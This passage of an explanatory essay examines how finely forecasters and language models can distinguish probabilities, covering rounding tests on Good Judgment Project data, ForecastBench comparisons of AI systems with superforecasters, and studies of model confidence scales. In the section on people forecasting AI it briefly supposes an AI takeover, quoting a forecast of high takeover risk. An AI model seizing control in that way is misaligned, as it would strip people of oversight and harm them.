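The book and the research papers differ on how much rounding it takes to make superforecasters less accurate. According to the book, superforecasters lost accuracy even when Mellers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points, while regular forecasters lost little even at 20. But in 2015, Mellers and her colleagues published a test of rounding to steps of 5, 10 and 33 points. They reported a significant loss for superforecasters at 10 points, which implies that they found none at 5. Two less accurate groups lost accuracy only at 33. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues describe the superforecasters' losses at 10 and 33 points and don't mention 5. They conclude that superforecasters can reliably make at least 12 distinctions, one more than the 11 multiples of ten from 0 to 100.

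Both accounts could be true. The book says only that accuracy fell, and a small fall could easily miss statistical significance. The 20-point figure also suggests that the book draws on a separate analysis. Still, the published evidence supports a more modest claim than the book's. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to multiples of ten would lose information, but nobody has shown that the difference between 37 and 38 percent is meaningful.

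Gregory Lewis, who argued against rounding off shaky guesses, thinks this is the wrong test, because rounding can lose accuracy even when the loss is too small to detect. He thinks every estimate probably has some error, and that better forecasters have less of it. He finds it implausible that people instead carry a fixed number of evenly spaced probabilities in their heads and gain more as they improve. Someone torn between 10 and 15 percent who leans towards 10 might say 12, and rounding this to 10 removes any sign that they considered a higher number. Lewis also points out that the measured losses grow steadily with coarser rounding and with better forecasters, as we would expect if finer rounding also caused losses too small for the tests to detect.

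He is probably right about superforecasters, but extra digits can still make a forecaster's score worse. Suppose rounding turns forecasts of 72 and 68 percent into 70. If the two sets of events happen 72 and 68 percent of the time, rounding worsens the score. If both happen 70 percent of the time, the extra digits are noise and rounding improves it. Rounding makes no difference if they happen 71 and 69 percent of the time. Unreliable digits are therefore worth keeping as long as at least half of the difference between the forecasts is real, which may not be true for an untrained forecaster.

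Fine distinctions matter little in the middle of the probability scale. For a well-calibrated forecaster, rounding to the nearest 10 points adds about 0.0008 to the average Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5 adds about 0.0002, which is about 0.2 percent of the superforecasters' mean score. Single points matter far more near 0 and 100 percent, because moving from 1 to 2 percent doubles the estimated probability.

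### Adding noise instead of rounding

The pseudonymous blogger niplav objects to rounding percentages at all. Equal bins put 96 percent and 99.99999 percent close together, though the odds are 24 to 1 and about ten million to 1. Log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), keep them far apart. Rounding can also improve a forecast's score by luck, as when 75 percent becomes 77 and the event happens, so in small data sets scores rise and fall as the rounding gets coarser.

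Niplav instead converts each forecast to log-odds, adds random noise, converts it back to a probability and calculates the logarithmic score, repeating this many times to average out chance variation. The noise is widened until the average score has worsened by 0.01, and that width is the measure of precision, with smaller widths meaning finer forecasts. The widths were 1.50 for the GJP's survey forecasts, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.32 for the prediction-tracking site PredictionBook and 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus.

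A width of 1.50 can move a forecast of 50 percent to anything between 32 and 68 percent. The cut-off of 0.01 is arbitrary, and a stricter one would give smaller widths, so the GJP's digits may not be as close to worthless as this range makes them look.

A more basic flaw is that the test's results barely depend on which events happened. Under logarithmic scoring, the difference between a forecast's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't equals the forecast's log-odds. Adding noise that averages zero to the log-odds doesn't change this difference on average, so the noise lowers the average score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. If we reversed every outcome in the data, so that good forecasters became terrible ones, the test would give the same widths apart from random variation. It mainly measures how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100 percent, because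 noise in log-odds lowers the score less there.

Rounding does use the outcomes, because merging 72 and 68 percent into 70 worsens the score only if the events given 72 percent happen more often than those given 68. Niplav's point about log-odds is still a good reason to make bins narrower towards the ends of the scale, and the much smaller losses for superforecasters under the official scale support this. Rounding in log-odds would combine the two ideas, but it would still need a large data set to smooth out the jumps.

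### How far the results reach

Everyone in the GJP's forecasting surveys answered in numbers. Friedman and colleagues rounded those numbers to imitate verbal phrases, rather than randomly assigning some people to use words and others to use percentages. They defend this by arguing that an analyst has to place a judgment somewhere on the scale before choosing a phrase, and that nobody can score a phrase without first turning it into a number. But in the 2017 experiment on national security officials, people who answered in percentages gave more extreme judgments than people who chose from phrases. The GJP data therefore show how much information rounding removes from numerical forecasts. An agency that switched from words to numbers might gain less than that, at least until it had trained its analysts.

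The forecasters were also volunteers, and 83 percent were men. People who choose to forecast in their spare time may be better at it than the average official. Friedman and colleagues think professionals could do at least as well, because they work on such questions every day and get more training than an hour online. This is plausible, but professionals also have reputations to protect, while the GJP's volunteers had little to lose by giving an exact number and being wrong.

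The project's questions were all about future events, whereas President Obama's advisers had to judge whether bin Laden was already in the compound. Friedman and colleagues expect judgments about the present to allow finer distinctions because the forecaster doesn't also have to consider what might change, but they have no data on this.

A more serious limit is that every question had to close during the tournament, so the data include no forecasts that look several years ahead. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. To check whether easy, last-minute forecasts explained their results, Friedman and colleagues separated out 109,240 "lay-ups", which were forecasts of at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent made within two weeks of the closing date. They divided the rest into three equal groups by time remaining, and the findings were generally consistent across all three.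 The findings also differed little by region or topic.

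## Fine-grained probabilities in forecasts about AI and by AI

### People forecasting AI

The GJP asked mainly about geopolitics, but researchers forecasting AI progress soon borrowed its methods. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, reviewed the project for lessons for AI forecasting. The review lists fifteen things associated with good forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. Precise probabilities come eleventh, well below past performance, frequent updating and teamwork. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, first wrote that rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points makes superforecasters less accurate. He changed this to 10 after a commenter noticed the mistake.

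Kokotajlo thought AI forecasters could gain a lot from the GJP's methods as a whole. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead had been more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, and 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone would be much more useful than 100. But he cautioned that the lessons might not apply to technology or the more distant future. AI Impacts also quotes Tetlock's admission that there is no evidence anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

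People still differ in how precisely they state forecasts about AI. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", a modest version of human-level AI, would arrive before 2028. The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

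Legg's forecast will earn a Brier score of about 0.12 if he is right and 0.42 if he is wrong, provided people can agree on what counts as Minimal AGI. One score won't show whether 65 was a better number than 60, but it can be added to his record. Christiano's statement can't be scored, because "high risk" depends on how bad the event is as well as how likely it is. Most people would call a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover high, even though a 10 percent chance of rain is low.

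The hardest questions concern disasters that are far off and perhaps very unlikely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The institute can't score the long-term forecasts yet, so its 2025 accuracy report used 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well and easily beat educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

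Finer probabilities don't correct an error like that. If a forecaster gives 12 percent to milestones that arrive 40 percent of the time, 12 is far too low, and rounding it to 10 makes little difference. Because the groups tied, we also can't use their short-term records to judge which group to trust about the long-term risks.

A sceptic can go further and say that "1 percent" means very little for a catastrophe that has never happened. Forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so the number may be only a feeling. Scoring is little help either, because it takes many outcomes to distinguish between small probabilities, and an AI takeover would supply at most one, with perhaps nobody left to record it. Suppose each of many possible disasters has a true chance of 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 3 percent. The second forecaster's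 expected Brier score is worse by only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004, and it would take about 400 independent questions for the average gap to be two standard errors above zero. If the true chance is 0.1 percent and the forecasts are 0.1 and 0.3 percent, it would take about 4,000 questions.

A threefold difference in the risk of a catastrophe could justify very different spending on prevention, so it would be odd to discard a forecast of that risk just because nobody can check it. Tetlock proposes, as AI Impacts describes, finding nearer and more precise questions whose answers bear on the big one. People can then publicly check part of a forecaster's reasoning. Forecasters still have to judge how much each answer should change their view of the big question, and nobody can score that judgment. For remote catastrophes, it seems reasonable to ask whether a forecaster means 0.1, 1 or 10 percent,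 but there is no good reason yet to read much into the difference between 2 and 3 percent.

### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers who use language models to forecast have copied the way superforecasters answer questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, told twelve models that they were superforecasters and gave them summaries of recent news. Lu instructed each model to consider what might raise or lower the forecast, give a range, and then give one probability. Lu asked each question five times, combined the answers and calculated Brier scores.

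Lu also asked the models to write a script in which Tetlock and the election forecaster Nate Silver discuss the event on the day the question resolves. This produced worse forecasts, raising the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 model from 0.135 to 0.199. Those models are now out of date, but people still ask models directly for a probability.

Combining a model's answers makes it harder to tell how finely the model can judge probabilities. If a model answers 10, 15, 15, 20 and 25 percent, the average is 17 percent. That forecast looks fine-grained, but the extra precision comes from the averaging, since every answer was a multiple of five. Even so, the average may well be more accurate than any one of the answers.

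The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute updates continually. Its "dataset questions" come from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

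"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one between them would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15 percent. The data therefore don't rule out a modest human lead, or an AI lead in Cassi's case.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts all date from one round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters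 for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten the bots in all its quarterly contests, though those contests ran from mid-2024 to mid-2025, which is a long time ago given how quickly AI changes.

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported a clear human lead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 for humans and 0.059 for the best AI. Three months later, Cassi's system was ahead of the same human baseline, so the baseline's age can't explain how quickly the gap closed.

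Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may copy their fine-grained forecasts from markets. When researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, the model mostly copied them. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the same figure. A copied forecast of 37 percent may be very good, but the traders distinguished 37 percent from 40, not the model. Good Judgment suspects that newer systems also copy market forecasts, but it hasn't shown this.

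The company's best example of human judgment conflicts slightly with Tetlock's advice. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, markets put the chance of an interest rate cut in the low 90s, and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dropped below 90 percent for a while. The superforecasters stayed at 100 percent, despite the maxim that nothing is 100 percent, and the Fed cut rates. Their certainty improved their score very little, since a forecast of 92 percent would have scored 0.0064 instead of zero.

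### Whether models use the whole scale

An AI system could match superforecasters' accuracy without making equally fine distinctions, so we also need to look at the probabilities that models give. In most of the research, a model answers a question that already has an answer, rather than making a forecast, and researchers then ask how confident it is that it answered correctly.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and required them to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of the questions, but only 79 percent of those answers were right.

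Between 89 and 97 percent of the models' numbers were multiples of five, compared with about three-quarters for the GJP's volunteers. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but these models appear to round even more than people do. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to 0 to 73, between 71 and 83 percent of the answers were still multiples of five. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

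A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a number), and it first assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Because Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B have public weights, Dai and Wang could examine these probabilities as well as the numbers the models stated. On the 0-to-100 scale, multiples of five received 92 and 94 percent of the probability that the two models gave to their most likely tokens. On a 0-to-20 scale, the shares fell to 67 and 70 percent, which is still a strong preference, since only 5 of the 21 numbers on that scale are multiples of five.

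The 0-to-20 scale also gave better results than the 0-to-100 scale. Dai and Wang measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to what its performance on the questions would allow. A score of 1 means no information is lost. The average for seven models, including one older model added for this test, was 0.70 on a 0-to-5 scale, 0.82 on 0 to 20 and 0.76 on 0 to 100. The 0-to-20 scale has as many settings as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that rarely uses other numbers loses little by switching to it.

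A model may still be able to use more than 21 settings. The measure divides answers into high and low confidence at a cut-off of 90 or 95 percent, so it misses any finer differences on either side. It also depends on which numbers a model gives most often. An answer of 95, the most common from GPT-5.2, counts as high confidence with a cut-off of 90 but low confidence with a cut-off of 95.

### Recovering the finer number

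A model may hold more information than the number it writes conveys. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to sort texts into categories and state its confidence in each label. This study too tested confidence in answers, not forecasting. On each of four sets of texts, the model used at most 12 different confidence values. On one set it used eight, and it gave exactly 95 percent more than half the time.

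Their remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each digit before writing it. Instead of keeping only the digit that the model wrote, they take an average over all ten possibilities:

confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*)

Each sum runs over the digits from 0 to 9. Suppose the model writes 95 after giving the first digit a 70 percent chance of being 9 and a 30 percent chance of being 8. The tens then contribute 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) = 87. If the second digit had an 80 percent chance of being 5 and a 20 percent chance of being 0, the units contribute 4, and the recovered confidence is 91 percent. This is approximate, because the second digit's probabilities were calculated after the model wrote a 9 and might have been different after an 8.

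This method raised the number of different confidence values from at most 12 to between 630 and 2,227. The finer scale helps someone who wants to accept only answers above a certain level of confidence. To get at least 98 percent accuracy on one set, a user relying on the stated numbers had to reject 39.7 percent of the answers, because the next lower cut-off gave slightly less than 98 percent accuracy. With the recovered numbers, the user had to reject only 28.1 percent.

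But the hundreds of values don't all mark meaningful differences in confidence. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 66.1 to 67.0 percent, and calibration barely changed. Producing these values also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Merdjanovska and colleagues got similar overall results by asking the model four times and averaging its stated confidence, which takes four times as much computation.

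### Labelled bins against free numbers

If models use so few numbers, it might be better to offer them fewer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models answer trivia questions and choose one of ten labelled bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In a separate test, the models could give any probability, and their calibration was generally worse. For one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions was 4 percentage points with bins and 18 without them, and the Brier score rose from 0.157 with bins to 0.202 without.

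Although the free numbers were less trustworthy at face value, they often improved discrimination. On the same questions, the chance that R1-Distill-Qwen gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one rose from 78 to 81 percent. For another model, GLM-Z1, it rose from 78 to 83 percent.

This matters because poor calibration is easier to repair. If a model assigns 95 percent to answers that are right 80 percent of the time, a developer can learn this from past results and replace 95 with 80. This correction cannot separate two answers that the model has put in the same bin. The bins may also have helped calibration simply by preventing extreme answers, since the top bin counts as 95 percent. The national security officials in the 2017 experiment similarly gave less extreme answers when they used words.

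Models often give users probabilities in words rather than numbers, which raises the old problem of what the words mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign numbers to eleven probability expressions. The averages were mostly close to those from studies of people, but the models put "possible" at about 51 percent, compared with 37 for people. In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a fresh query what number the word meant. Most models were fairly consistent, but a few did no better than chance.

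### Training on real events

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, studied forecasts of real events. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about politics, business, sport and other news, and tested it on another 965. The questions were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. The model made eight forecasts for each training question, and the training made responses more likely if their forecasts scored above the average of the eight.

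The team trained five versions, each with a different scoring rule. All five rules reward honest probabilities, but they penalize errors differently across the scale. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, depending on the rule. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the original, which was sensible because only 28.5 percent of the test events happened.

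Calibration depended more on the scoring rule. The average calibration error fell from 11 to about 4 percentage points with logarithmic scoring, but only to 9.5 with a rule that is most sensitive around 50 percent. The Brier-trained version at first had a slightly better Brier score than the log-trained one, but this advantage disappeared when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each rule.

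A model can learn to lower its forecasts without learning to make finer distinctions. For example, it can learn to say 20 percent instead of 40 without learning to tell 20 from 22. The reward for the larger change is also much clearer. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 20 percent has a Brier score 0.12 better than a forecast of 40 percent, but only 0.0084 better than a forecast of 22 percent.

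Friedman and colleagues' rounding test would be a more direct check. None of these studies of language models applied it to forecasts of events, though Turtel and colleagues have suitable data. Their 965 test questions might be enough to show whether three bins are too few, but probably not whether the last digit of a forecast carries information. If a system can see market prices, researchers would also have to remove them first, or they might measure how finely the traders can judge rather than how finely the system can.
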